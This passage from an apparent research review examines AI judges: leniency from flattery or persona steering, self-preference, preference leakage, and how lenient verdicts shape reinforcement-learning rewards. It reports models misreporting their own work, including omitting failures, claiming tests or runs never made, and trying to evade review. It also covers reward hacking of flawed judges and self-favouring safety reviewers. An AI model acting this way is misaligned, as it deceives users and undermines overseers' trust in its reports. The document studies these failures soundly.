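where λ sets how much the feedback counts. They report that the feedback deteriorated when the model trained only for accurate marks, and that human evaluators preferred the feedback of the model that trained for both.

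A simpler explanation than transfer from marking to feedback is that both were parts of the same response, and the update reinforces or discourages the whole response. With no reward for good feedback, the feedback could change in any way that didn't make the marking worse. A test of transfer has to train the model on one task and test it on the other in a separate prompt.

### Making a judge kinder without training it

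Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, came closest to the missing experiment, because they changed a model's internals and then had it mark work by third parties. They built steering vectors for seven traits and their opposites, such as evil and good, or impolite and polite. Three models then marked 4,500 answers to school questions, once without steering and once under each trait. The same three models simulated the students.

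Models steered towards "good" or "optimistic" generally gave higher marks than the unsteered model, and those steered towards "evil" or "impolite" gave lower ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest upward shifts were 0.029 for Qwen3-4B, 0.023 for Qwen3-32B and 0.233 for gpt-oss-20b. The gpt-oss-20b shift is equivalent to 0.7 of a point on a three-point question. Marks for literature and language answers moved 2.5 to 3 times as much as marks for science answers, probably because the science marking schemes left less to the judge's discretion. Within each model, the shift was about the same for every kind of simulated student.

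So a change of character alone can make a grader more lenient towards people it isn't talking to. The argument for transfer depends on this effect, which politeness towards the person addressed can't easily explain. The evidence for flattery in particular is weaker, because sycophancy, one of the traits tested, wasn't the most lenient setting in any of the three models, so it raised marks by at most 0.03 in the two Qwen models. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards hallucination also raised marks, by 0.142, and Wu and Henriksson suggest that a judge that is less reliable on facts may miss faults. Some of the leniency may therefore come from impaired judgment rather than kindness.

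Ordinary conversations can have a similar effect if the assistant keeps notes. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models a tool for writing notes that carry over to later sessions. In some conversations, a user described a painful event, such as the loss of a pet or a job, asked for kindness, and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurts. In others, a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through, and was frustrated at having been reassured instead of corrected. In a new session, the model then read its own note and assessed the user's work.

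The notes about kindness affected work that had nothing to do with the original conversation:

| Measure | Model | Without a note | With a note about kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors in mathematics | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| Missed errors in mathematics | Opus 4.7 | 15.6% | 21.8% |
| Missed fallacies in arguments | Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Missed fallacies in arguments | Fable 5 | 18.7% | 24.2% |
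| Preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 84.0% |

The models also graded mathematics olympiad proofs as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, and the researchers coded these grades from 0 to 3. On flawed proofs, the notes about kindness raised the average grade by 0.18 for Opus 4.7 and 0.11 for Opus 4.8, but had no clear effect on the other three models' grades. Grades given under a fixed scheme again moved less than choices of taste, such as which poem was better.

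Notes about rigor had a larger effect in the opposite direction. The models found fault with at most 4% of sound arguments without a note, but with a rigor note, Sonnet 5 found fault with 64.5% and Opus 4.7 with 60.5%. All five models also gave lower grades to strong proofs. Rigor notes may have had a larger effect partly because about 92% of them contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with about 48% of kindness notes.

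All the work in the experiment belonged to the user, so the leniency could be politeness to that particular person. The mathematics test also contained only incorrect solutions, so it cannot show whether the models got worse at finding errors (a lower Pc) or said "correct" more often when unsure (a higher P+).

A direct instruction to be lenient sometimes has almost no effect. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small open-weight models mark answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions as correct or incorrect. They gave some of the judges a persona, such as a lenient one told to give partial credit and forgive errors. When the judges had to answer in a single word, the lenient persona cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because the model accepted more wrong answers, but it changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.1 points. A strict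 persona cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy by a similar amount, from 87.6% to 75.7%, when the model reasoned at length first.

The personas may have had little effect on the stronger judges because those judges were given the correct answer, which leaves less room for leniency than grading an essay without an answer key. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge's errors were too lenient or too strict. Qwen3-4B became about two points more accurate with the lenient persona and about one and a half points with the strict one, so the personas can't simply have shifted its severity in opposite directions.

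Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, tested agreeableness more directly. They had five models play people with high or low levels of various personality traits and rate, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage was to a search query. Low agreeableness most consistently brought the ratings closer to human ones. With DeepSeek-V3 on one dataset, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.275 to 0.308.

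This fits the idea that agreeable judges are too generous, but doesn't establish it. Agreement could improve because the model gave lower ratings or because it got better at telling passages apart. Lower ratings alone could help, because 62% of the passages in that dataset were irrelevant and deserved a 0. The prompt for low agreeableness also told the model to offer "critical analysis" and point out flaws, so it was partly an instruction to judge more carefully.

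### Prompts and training can have different effects

These experiments show that a kinder stance can raise the marks a model gives, which supports the premise that a judge's disposition can affect its scores, but they don't show that training on flattering data would produce that stance. A note or a prompt tells the model what to do, and the effect ends when the text is removed. Training examples contain no such instruction, so the model has to infer a pattern from many comments, and the same comments fit several patterns, including "open with a compliment", "be gentle with the author" and "this essay is good".

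A comparison in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* suggests that prompting a model and changing its network can have quite different effects on its feedback. Prompts made Llama 3.1 8B's feedback less positive, but pruning the network left average positivity unchanged, although positivity about mathematics rose from 47.3 to 56.8 and positivity about arguments fell from 54.5 to 50.0. In a second model, the prompts again reduced average positivity, but pruning raised it from 42.2 to 47.9.

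Prompting and training sometimes change a model's behavior in the same direction but by different amounts. When Ibrahim and colleagues prompted two models to be warm, errors rose less, and less consistently, than they had with fine-tuning. In the informal test of compliments, prompting had a stronger effect than training. An estimate of training's effect based on prompting could therefore be too high or too low.

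A judge that resists lenient prompts could still become lenient if trained on flattering data. Qwen3-14B may ignore a lenient persona because its training taught it to follow the answer key, and flattering data in that training could weaken the habit.

### A design that would isolate transfer

The decisive experiment would train identical copies of one assistant on different data. One group would train on flattering comments on users' work, another on accurate comments on the same work, matched for length and warmth, and a third on the same amount of conversation with no feedback in it. Comparing the flattering and accurate groups would isolate the effect of flattery. Comparing the accurate and non-feedback groups would show the effect of training on feedback itself, and comparing the non-feedback group with the starting model would show the effect of any further training.

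One model should write all three datasets, because if different models wrote the comments, their other habits could affect the comparison. Sycophancy may spread even through examples that look harmless, as the title of *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) indicates. The comments should contain no marks, since the copies would otherwise learn to give high numbers directly. Teachers could check the flattery by guessing each mark from the comment alone.

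All the copies would then mark new essays of known quality. Half the prompts would say that the essay is the user's and half that it is a stranger's. Both would make the same request for a mark, unlike the two versions of the Reddit posts that Li and colleagues used. Suppose the essays deserve an average of 3.0 out of 6 and the copies give these average marks:

| Training data | User's essays | Strangers' essays |
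|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Conversation without feedback | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Accurate feedback | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Flattering feedback | 4.3 | 3.6 |

For strangers' essays, the effect of flattery is 3.6 − 3.1 = 0.5. This is the transfer to grading. For the user's own essays, it is 4.3 − 3.3 = 1.0. The difference between these differences is

(4.3 − 3.3) − (3.6 − 3.1) = 0.5

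so half of the extra leniency towards users depends on their being the author, and the other half reaches everyone.

Simpler comparisons would get this wrong. The model trained on flattery marks users' essays 0.7 higher than strangers', but 0.2 of that gap also appears in the model trained on accurate feedback. Comparing the flattering model with the starting model on strangers' essays would give a transfer estimate of 0.4, because training on accurate feedback makes the marks slightly harsher.

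The experiment has to report the effect on strangers' essays as well as the difference-in-differences, which doesn't measure transfer on its own. The difference-in-differences would be zero if flattering data raised everyone's marks by a point, even though transfer would be complete, and 1.0 if only users' marks rose by a point, with no transfer to grading. Together, the two numbers would help to separate the four accounts of what the model learns.

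The same method can show whether the judge becomes generous or just less discerning. Suppose half of the strangers' essays deserve a 2 and the other half deserve a 4. The accurately trained model gives them 2.3 and 3.9, and the flattering one gives them 3.1 and 4.1. Flattery has raised the weak essays' marks by 0.8 and the strong essays' marks by only 0.2, so the gap has shrunk from 1.6 points to 1.0. Subtracting half a point from every mark would restore the average but leave the gap at 1.0.

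The experiments also need to vary the format of the judge's answer. If flattering data raise marks by 0.5 when the judge writes its reasons first and by 0.1 when it gives only a number, most of the effect depends on the written reasons. Pairwise comparisons would detect a loss of discernment but not a uniform rise in marks. Pass-or-fail verdicts on a mixture of sound and faulty work would provide estimates of both Pc and P+, which Liang and colleagues' mathematics test couldn't provide.

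A null result would mean little unless the copies had learned to flatter, so the researchers would have to check whether the copies flatter users when commenting on new work. They could also vary the amount of flattery in the data and plot leniency in grading against flattery in feedback, much as Mukherjee and colleagues plotted one subject against another. A steep line would suggest that leniency rises with flattery, while a flat line would suggest that a model can become more flattering without changing how it grades.

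The number of training runs would matter more than the number of essays. Two copies trained on the same data can still end up with slightly different standards. Suppose this alone makes a copy's average mark vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. With one copy per dataset, the difference between two datasets has a standard error of 0.28 (0.2 × √2), however many essays the copies mark. With five copies per dataset, the standard error is 0.13, which is small enough to detect a transfer of half a point but not a tenth. The essays should also answer many different questions, because Nik Khah and Bahreini used ten story prompts and had wide margins as a result.

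These experiments would not be especially expensive. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the behavior of five models with fewer than 4,000 replies. The models that Yang and colleagues studied would be good candidates because their fine-tuning data are public, so researchers could measure how much flattering feedback each model had already been trained on.

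## When the model judges its own work

The same model may both do a task and decide whether the result is good enough. A coding agent, for example, often reviews its own patch before it reports that a task is finished. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, give other examples, such as a model that labels training data and then removes the labels that look wrong, and a medical assistant that checks whether its advice included the right safety warnings.

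*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output, or the output of closely related models, above equally good work by others. It differs from leniency, since a judge that adds a point to every essay, including its own, is lenient but has no self-preference. A judge can also be harsh to every model and still have self-preference, for example if it takes two points off other models' essays but only one off its own.

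### Why a model might score its own work highly

Suppose several models write essays on driverless cars and one of them marks the whole set. It gives its own essays an average of 4.4 out of 6 and the others' essays an average of 3.6. Its essays may simply be better. Their text may also be familiar, since a model is likely to find its own phrasing natural and its own reasoning convincing. Or the judge may favor anything that it believes to be its own, whatever the text is like. As a rough sum,

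gap = quality + familiarity + label

where each term is the number of points that the cause contributes. Only familiarity and the label count as self-preference. General generosity cancels out, because a single judge gives both sets of marks. It doesn't cancel out when researchers compare a model's marks for itself with its peers' marks, as in the twelve-model peer study.

Researchers can estimate the quality term by having people mark the essays blind. If teachers who don't know who wrote each essay give the model's essays 0.3 points more than the others, quality explains 0.3 of the 0.8-point gap. Researchers can also pick pairs of essays that the teachers scored equally and see which one the judge prefers. But two essays with the same mark can still differ in ways the mark misses, so the judge's preference may still reflect quality. This is less of a problem on tasks with known answers,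 because quality can't explain why a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one.

To measure the effect of the label, researchers can show the judge every essay twice, once described as its own and once as another model's. The text is identical, so quality and familiarity don't affect the difference in marks. If the judge's marks are 0.1 higher when an essay is described as its own, the label accounts for 0.1 of the gap. The remaining 0.4 comes from familiarity and any differences in quality that the teachers missed.

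Removing the names altogether is a weaker control, because the judge may recognize its own style.

### Recognition and familiar text

The best-known explanations of self-preference come from two 2024 studies. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from other writers' with better-than-chance accuracy. Fine-tuning models to recognize their own text more reliably also made them prefer it more. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that model judges rated text higher than human raters did when the judges found it predictable, whether or not they had written it. A model usually finds its own writing predictable, so it could favor that writing without recognizing it.

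Later results complicate both explanations. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, more predictable writing didn't come with a clear preference for predictable stories. Familiarity may still play a role, since a text can also be familiar in its reasoning or layout. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. But when the stronger models were wrong, they were also more biased towards their own answers.

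This second finding matters most for self-review. A model may deserve the high average score it gives itself and still misjudge the faulty work that the review was meant to catch.

### The same transcript under two names

Anthropic often has Claude models review records of what other Claude models did, so a judge that favored its own family could hide bad behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the company's tests of that model, describes a check that used false labels. The records, or transcripts, came from a small Claude model that was not among the judges. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model, and the judge scored how safe the agent's behavior was. The bias is then

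label bias = average score with the Claude label − average score with the other label

on a scale from 0 to 10. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 sets out four versions of the test. The prompt either did or didn't tell the judge that it was Claude, and the judge either could or couldn't reason before giving a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 report further results:

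| Judge | Bias towards transcripts labeled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the prompt said that the judge was Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four versions |
| An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not statistically significant |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 points, depending on the version |
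| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None significant |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points, statistically clear |

The bias is small in most of these models, but it hasn't fallen steadily. Opus 4.7 had more of it than Opus 4.6, and a clear bias reappeared in Mythos 5.1 after Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had shown none.

An average can also hide the large errors that matter to a safety reviewer. An average bias of 0.1 could mean that every transcript gained a tenth of a point, which would hardly matter. It could also mean that one transcript in fifty gained five points, which might be enough to clear an agent that had misled its user.

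The test measures only the effect of the label, so it can't detect favoritism that comes from familiar text. This limits what it shows about Anthropic's other evaluations, such as the one in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored how well Mythos Preview followed Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic accepts that a model that reasons like its grader may get a higher score than it deserves, but considers the effect small and cites an earlier self-preference test. If that test also varied only the label, it can't show that the effect is small. Two Claude models could share a mistaken view of what the constitution requires, and the grader would then approve the mistake regardless of which model was named as the source.

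### Judges that grade their own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a case in which familiarity is likely to matter. Developers often train a small *student* model on a larger model's answers, then have a large model judge the result. *Preference leakage* occurs when the judge overrates the student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers. The judge may be that same model or one from the same family, or one of the two may have learned from the other.

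In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from base models, because ordinary chat versions might already have learned from other models' answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the trained copies' answers on two public benchmarks.

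Take two large models, A and B, and their students. Let W(A, B) be the share of comparisons that A's student wins when B is the judge. For A's student,

average = [W(A, A) + W(A, B)] / 2

excess = [W(A, A) − average] / average

and the preference leakage score is the mean of the excesses for the two students. Suppose that each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, and the other judge gives that student only 40%. The average is 50% for both students, so the score is 20%. Both judges see the same answers, so a student that is simply better doesn't produce a high score by itself.

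The scores, averaged over the benchmarks, were as follows:

| Student model | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 16.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 27.9% | 21.9% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is widespread, but every large leakage score comes from a pair that includes Gemini. The score doesn't show which judge in a pair is biased. If GPT-4o split the wins evenly between the two students and Gemini gave its own student 70% of them, the score would be about 21%. Gemini may therefore account for most of the effect. GPT-4o and Llama may also write so similarly that neither favored its own student much.

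The smallest students tended to have the highest scores. The researchers suggest that small models mainly learn surface features such as formatting, which the judge then rewards. The bias also grew with the share of training data from the related model, and it was strongest on subjective questions. The judges had difficulty recognizing their students' answers, so the bias seems to come more from a preference for familiar text than from recognizing a related model.

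Preference leakage could affect flattering feedback in particular. Existing models write some of the comments that new assistants learn from. If a judge related to those models later rates a new assistant's comments, it may score praise in its own family's style higher than a blunt but accurate verdict. Preference leakage was also strongest on subjective matters, and the quality of feedback is largely subjective. However, the experiment didn't test feedback, and its student models weren't selected for flattery.

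### Whether self-review improves the work

In self-critique, a model lists the faults in its own draft, and it may then revise the draft in response. This helps if the model catches and repairs more faults than it introduces. Let r be the share of drafts that are right, FA the share of wrong drafts that the model accepts, and TA the share of right drafts that it accepts. If revision repairs a wrong draft with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b, then

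change in the share that is right = (1 − r)(1 − FA)f − r(1 − TA)b

The Claude reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study accepted 59% of wrong patches and 91% of right ones. Those patches were other agents' work, but suppose a model reviews its own drafts equally well and half of them are right. Suppose also that revision fixes half of the wrong drafts it rejects (f = 0.5) and breaks half of the right ones it rejects (b = 0.5). One round of review would then raise the share of right drafts from 50% to 58%. If the model accepted 90% of wrong drafts and still 91% of right ones, the share would barely rise.

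A model's approval rate for its own work can rise much faster than the quality of that work. In the first example, the model initially accepts 75% of its drafts. If it then accepts every revised draft because the revision addresses its criticisms, it ends up approving all of them, though only 58% are right.

In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu and colleagues found that self-refinement made models' output more fluent and easier to understand, but also increased the models' bias toward their own output. Accurate feedback from outside the model reduced this bias.

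Reviewing its own work can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. When Kim and Khashabi's models compared their own answer with another model's, they abandoned 31% of their right answers. A mistaken critique could have a similar effect, so more self-criticism won't necessarily improve a model's work.

Mancoridis and Hitzig examined how well models' judgments of their own output match what they had set out to produce. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model wrote a valid example of a concept and later judged whether it was valid. In another, it deliberately wrote an invalid example, so a consistent judge should reject it. The researchers corrected the agreement rates for chance:

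corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what guessing would produce, and a negative score is worse than guessing.

Agreement was higher for valid examples (0.89) than for invalid ones (0.67), as it would be if models leaned towards approving their own output. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on its invalid examples, so it usually called them valid, though it may sometimes have failed to write an invalid one. But when models listed attributes of a concept, agreement was lower for lists of true attributes (0.78) than for lists of deliberately wrong ones (0.91), which a general habit of self-approval would not produce.

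A model's agreement with itself also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency with how often they reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after accounting for performance on standard benchmarks. One plausible reason is that a model that consistently misinterprets a symptom will give the wrong advice and then approve it. This is a correlation across only ten models, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. It is still a good reason not to count a model's approval of its own answer as independent confirmation.

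### Faults that a model notices but leaves out

A model sometimes reports favorably on its own work even though it noticed a problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude analyzed data containing broken measurements, using code that mishandled them, for example by counting them as zeros. In the most common failure, Claude noticed the questionable logic but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to report false numbers on this test.

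Another of the company's tests resembles ordinary self-review more closely. The model receives a coding session that appears to be its own work and contains failures, such as tests that don't pass or features it never built. A user then asks for a summary without asking whether anything went wrong. Mythos Preview left out important failures 27.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Some self-reports are false. In Anthropic's examples of Mythos 5's shortcomings, the model once said it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't, and once tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second strategy had won decisively "in my runs", though it had run nothing. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions, and the descriptions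 for that passage referred to inventing the experiment. Such descriptions can be unreliable, but these suggest that the claim wasn't an honest mistake.

If a model already represents a fault internally but doesn't report it to the user, more careful checking alone wouldn't fix the problem. Flattery seems most likely to matter at this reporting step.

### Whether flattery training should add to self-preference

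None of the four accounts of what a model learns from flattering data predicts a larger self-preference by itself. Any account that predicts higher marks for the model's own work also predicts higher marks for other work.

Flattering data could affect self-preference directly. A model trained to write flattering comments will be more familiar with them, so it may rate them above accurate criticism when it judges feedback. The story experiment suggests this effect could be small.

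The Claude results are weak evidence that flattery and self-preference don't always rise together. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models. But it was also the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias towards the Claude label. The evidence is weak because it comes from one model with a tiny bias, and because the sycophancy measure combines excessive praise with agreement and apology, which might hide a change in praise alone.

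Outside a laboratory, self-review usually happens in a conversation with a user who wants to hear that the task is finished. If the model approves its work, the cause could be a tendency to please the user or a preference for its own output. A user who says "That looks great, are we done?" may get a yes even from a model with no self-preference. The same model might find fault with identical work if the user seemed to want criticism.

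### A test that separates the two motives

To separate the motives, researchers could vary the supposed author and the user's wishes independently. They would take one set of finished tasks, some sound and some faulty, and attribute each to the model itself in half the prompts and to another model in the other half. In each half, the user would sometimes hope that the work is finished and sometimes hope to find faults before a deadline. Suppose the model accepts faulty work at these rates:

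| Supposed author | User hopes it is finished | User hopes to find faults |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 50% | 30% |
| Another model | 45% | 25% |

If judging its own work made a model 5 percentage points more lenient regardless of what the user wanted, and a user's hope that the work was finished added 20 points regardless of who did it, most of the extra leniency would come from pleasing the user. If the model favored its own work only when the user hoped it was finished, self-preference might itself be a form of pleasing the user, since users often want their own assistant to have succeeded.

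A prompt such as "Looks like you did a great job!" may suggest that the user has checked the work, which would give the model some reason to agree. The user should therefore say that they haven't looked at the work yet. The work should also appear in the same place in every conversation, because a model may treat its own earlier messages differently from pasted text for reasons unrelated to authorship. A version with no user would show how much leniency remains when the model has nobody to please.

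The set has to include sound work because a model told that the user wants faults may start inventing them. If it rejects more sound work as well as more faulty work, the request has made it harsher but not more discerning. Researchers could then give the faulty work it accepted to a fresh copy of the model and ask only for a list of defects. The model could have detected any fault that the copy finds, so leaving it out looks more like an attempt to please, whereas a fault that the copy also misses points to ordinary error.

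Anthropic's coding-summary test already has part of this design. Some users ask for the summary neutrally and others praise the work first, but the overall rates combine the two, so they can't show how much the praise matters. Adding the same sessions with the work attributed to another model would separate the effect of authorship from the effect of wanting to please the user.

The full test would be most informative if it compared copies of one assistant, some trained on flattering feedback and others on accurate feedback. If flattering feedback widened the gap between the model's scores for hopeful and critical users, the model would have learned to please. If it widened the gap between the scores for the model's own work and another model's, it would have increased self-preference. An equal rise in scores across all four cells would mean that the model had become more lenient towards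 all work, including its own.

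## What a lenient judge does when its verdicts become rewards

The effect of leniency depends on both the judge and how the developer uses its verdicts. A judge that marks every essay one point too high can still be a good source of rewards, because many training methods use only the differences between its marks. Other kinds of leniency can fill a training set with faulty work or teach a model to flatter.

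### Four ways verdicts enter training

In *filtering*, a model writes many candidate answers, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps those that reach a pass mark as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

In *preference labeling*, the judge picks the better of two answers or scores both for comparison. The developer then uses the labeled pairs to train an assistant directly through DPO or to train a reward model.

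A judge can also score outputs directly during reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward depends on how its score compares with the group's average. In rubric-based versions, the judge checks each answer against a list of criteria and adds up the points.

The last, less obvious route is through the reward model's initial weights. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score. If that language model tended to favor flattery, some of that tendency might remain after training.

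A *self-rewarding* model judges its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model answered prompts, scored its answers and trained on the resulting preferences, and the new version repeated the process. Both its answers and its judging improved, but the experiment ran for only three rounds in a single setting.

### Leniency that cancels out

Suppose three answers to the same prompt deserve 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a lenient judge gives them 5, 7 and 9. Any preference pair made from these scores is the same as before, because the order hasn't changed. GRPO gives the same result too. It calculates

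reward signal = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

and both sets of scores produce −1.22, 0 and +1.22. A positive signal makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes some of the bunching towards the middle seen in essay marking. If a judge gave 5, 6 and 7, the signals would again be −1.22, 0 and +1.22. This works only if the judge keeps the relative spacing between answers, and a judge that can give only whole marks may have to give two different answers the same mark.

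GRPO cancels a judge's leniency even when it varies between prompts. If a judge scores poems generously and proofs harshly, GRPO still compares each poem only with other poems written for the same prompt. A filter that applied the same pass mark to every prompt would keep too many poems.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, FA and TA are again the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge accepts. If its mistakes are otherwise random, a wrong answer earns FA on average and a right one earns TA. Subtracting the group average leaves only the difference, TA − FA. This difference equals Pc in Thakur and colleagues' model, so it does not depend on P+, the judge's tendency to say "correct" when in doubt.

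In the idealized model of GRPO that Rad, Filom and colleagues present in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training eliminates wrong answers if TA − FA is positive and makes them dominant if it is negative. If it is zero, the language model drifts without learning. The two trivia judges described earlier have almost equal values of TA − FA, 0.70 for the lenient Mistral-7B and 0.68 for the strict JudgeLM-7B.

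Leniency can still affect the speed of learning. According to the same analysis, the average gap in reward signal between right and wrong answers is

gap = (TA − FA) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. When 30% of the answers are right, this gives 1.40 for Mistral-7B and 1.54 for JudgeLM-7B. When 90% are right, it gives 2.24 and 1.45. The lenient judge would therefore teach slightly more slowly at first and considerably faster later, when the strict judge's main effect is to reject good answers.

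Experiments with artificial errors mostly agree with the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems, and it switched from learning to unlearning as TA − FA crossed zero, as predicted. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares a checker that accepted 30% of wrong programs and rejected 5% of right ones with one that had the two rates reversed. The trained models' scores peaked at 0.905 and 0.900. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the small difference means little.

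False acceptances may still be somewhat worse than false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares two of Rad and colleagues' results in which TA − FA was 0.3. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

Natural leniency can be fairly harmless too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training with rewards from programming tests that accepted some wrong code but still distinguished correct code from wrong code on average. Wrong code didn't become more common, even though close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs.

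### Leniency that changes the signal

The cancellation fails when the judge's scores reach the top of the scale or when only some answers benefit. For three answers that deserve 4, 6 and 8, GRPO would produce these signals:

| Leniency | Scores given | Reward signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6, 8 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| 1 extra point for every answer | 5, 7, 9 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| 3 extra points, with a maximum of 10 | 7, 9, 10 | −1.34, +0.27, +1.07 |
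| 6 extra points, with a maximum of 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 extra points for the weakest answer's style | 7, 6, 8 | 0, −1.22, +1.22 |

If a lenient judge adds three points to each score and scores are capped, training starts to reinforce the mediocre answer. If it adds six, the scores tie and the model can't learn anything from the group. Preference labeling has the same problem, because tied scores don't show which answer to prefer.

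In practice, judges do give many answers the maximum score. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro score translations from seven datasets. When it scored them one at a time, it gave the maximum to between 28% and 64% of them, depending on the dataset. When it saw competing translations together, that range fell to between 22% and 40%, and its average ranking accuracy rose from 56% to 70% on the six datasets with human-based rankings. Many of the translations that had received top marks therefore differed in quality.

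The researchers also trained a translation model with GRPO, using a reward model that scored each translation separately. The scores rose quickly and leveled off near the maximum. Yang and colleagues suggest that the translation model had learned to trigger top scores, after which the reward offered little further guidance.

Leniency towards a particular style is more dangerous, because a model trained with reinforcement learning can find the style and produce more of it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly accepted answers with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. In another study, a language-model judge gave too much credit to phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of the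 trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

A low error rate at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee safety. A judge might overrate only one essay in a hundred, but if the overrated essays all share an opening that the model can copy, training can make that opening common. For this to happen, the model must already write that opening occasionally, and the opening must reliably raise the score. In the arithmetic experiment, the model didn't exploit a feature that worked only half the time.

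The theory's prediction that any judge with a positive TA − FA will improve a model also depends on the judge's errors being random. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. An 81% accurate judge would normally have a TA − FA well above zero.

Rubrics don't remove the problem. If a judge makes random errors at the same rate on every criterion, its generosity cancels out, as it does for whole answers. But a model can learn which criteria are easy to appear to meet. In a medical experiment covered by the survey, some criteria earned credit only after training began. Under a weak judge, the undeserved share of this new credit grew from 39% to 65%. The share showed no such trend under a stronger judge, but other judges working without the rubric still preferred the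 original model's answers on 78% of prompts, apparently because the rubric had left out something important.

### Filtering with a pass mark

If only answers that reach a pass mark are used for training, a judge that is equally lenient to every answer still changes the training set. Suppose the pass mark is 5 and three answers deserve 4, 6 and 8. Only two should pass, but a judge that adds a point to each score passes all three. Keeping only the best answer to each prompt would avoid this, since adding a point to every score doesn't change which answer is best.

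The two trivia judges are nearly equal under GRPO but very different as filters. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate answers and 30% of them are correct:

| | Mistral-7B | JudgeLM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 96% of 300 = 288 | 74% of 300 = 222 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% of 700 = 182 | 6% of 700 = 42 |
| Size of the kept set | 470 | 264 |
| Share of the kept set that is correct | 61% | 84% |

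In general, if a share s of the candidates is correct,

correct share of the kept set = s × TA / [s × TA + (1 − s) × FA]

When a judge filters answers, the odds that a kept answer is correct are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the judge's true acceptance rate to its false acceptance rate (TA/FA). This ratio is about 3.7 for Mistral-7B and 12.3 for JudgeLM-7B. GRPO depends on the difference between the two rates, while the purity of a filtered set depends on their ratio, so a few extra false acceptances affect filtering much more than GRPO.

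A lenient filter is least useful on hard tasks, where correct answers are rare and a developer most needs help finding them. If only 5% of the candidates are correct, the set Mistral-7B keeps is 16% correct and the set JudgeLM-7B keeps is 39% correct.

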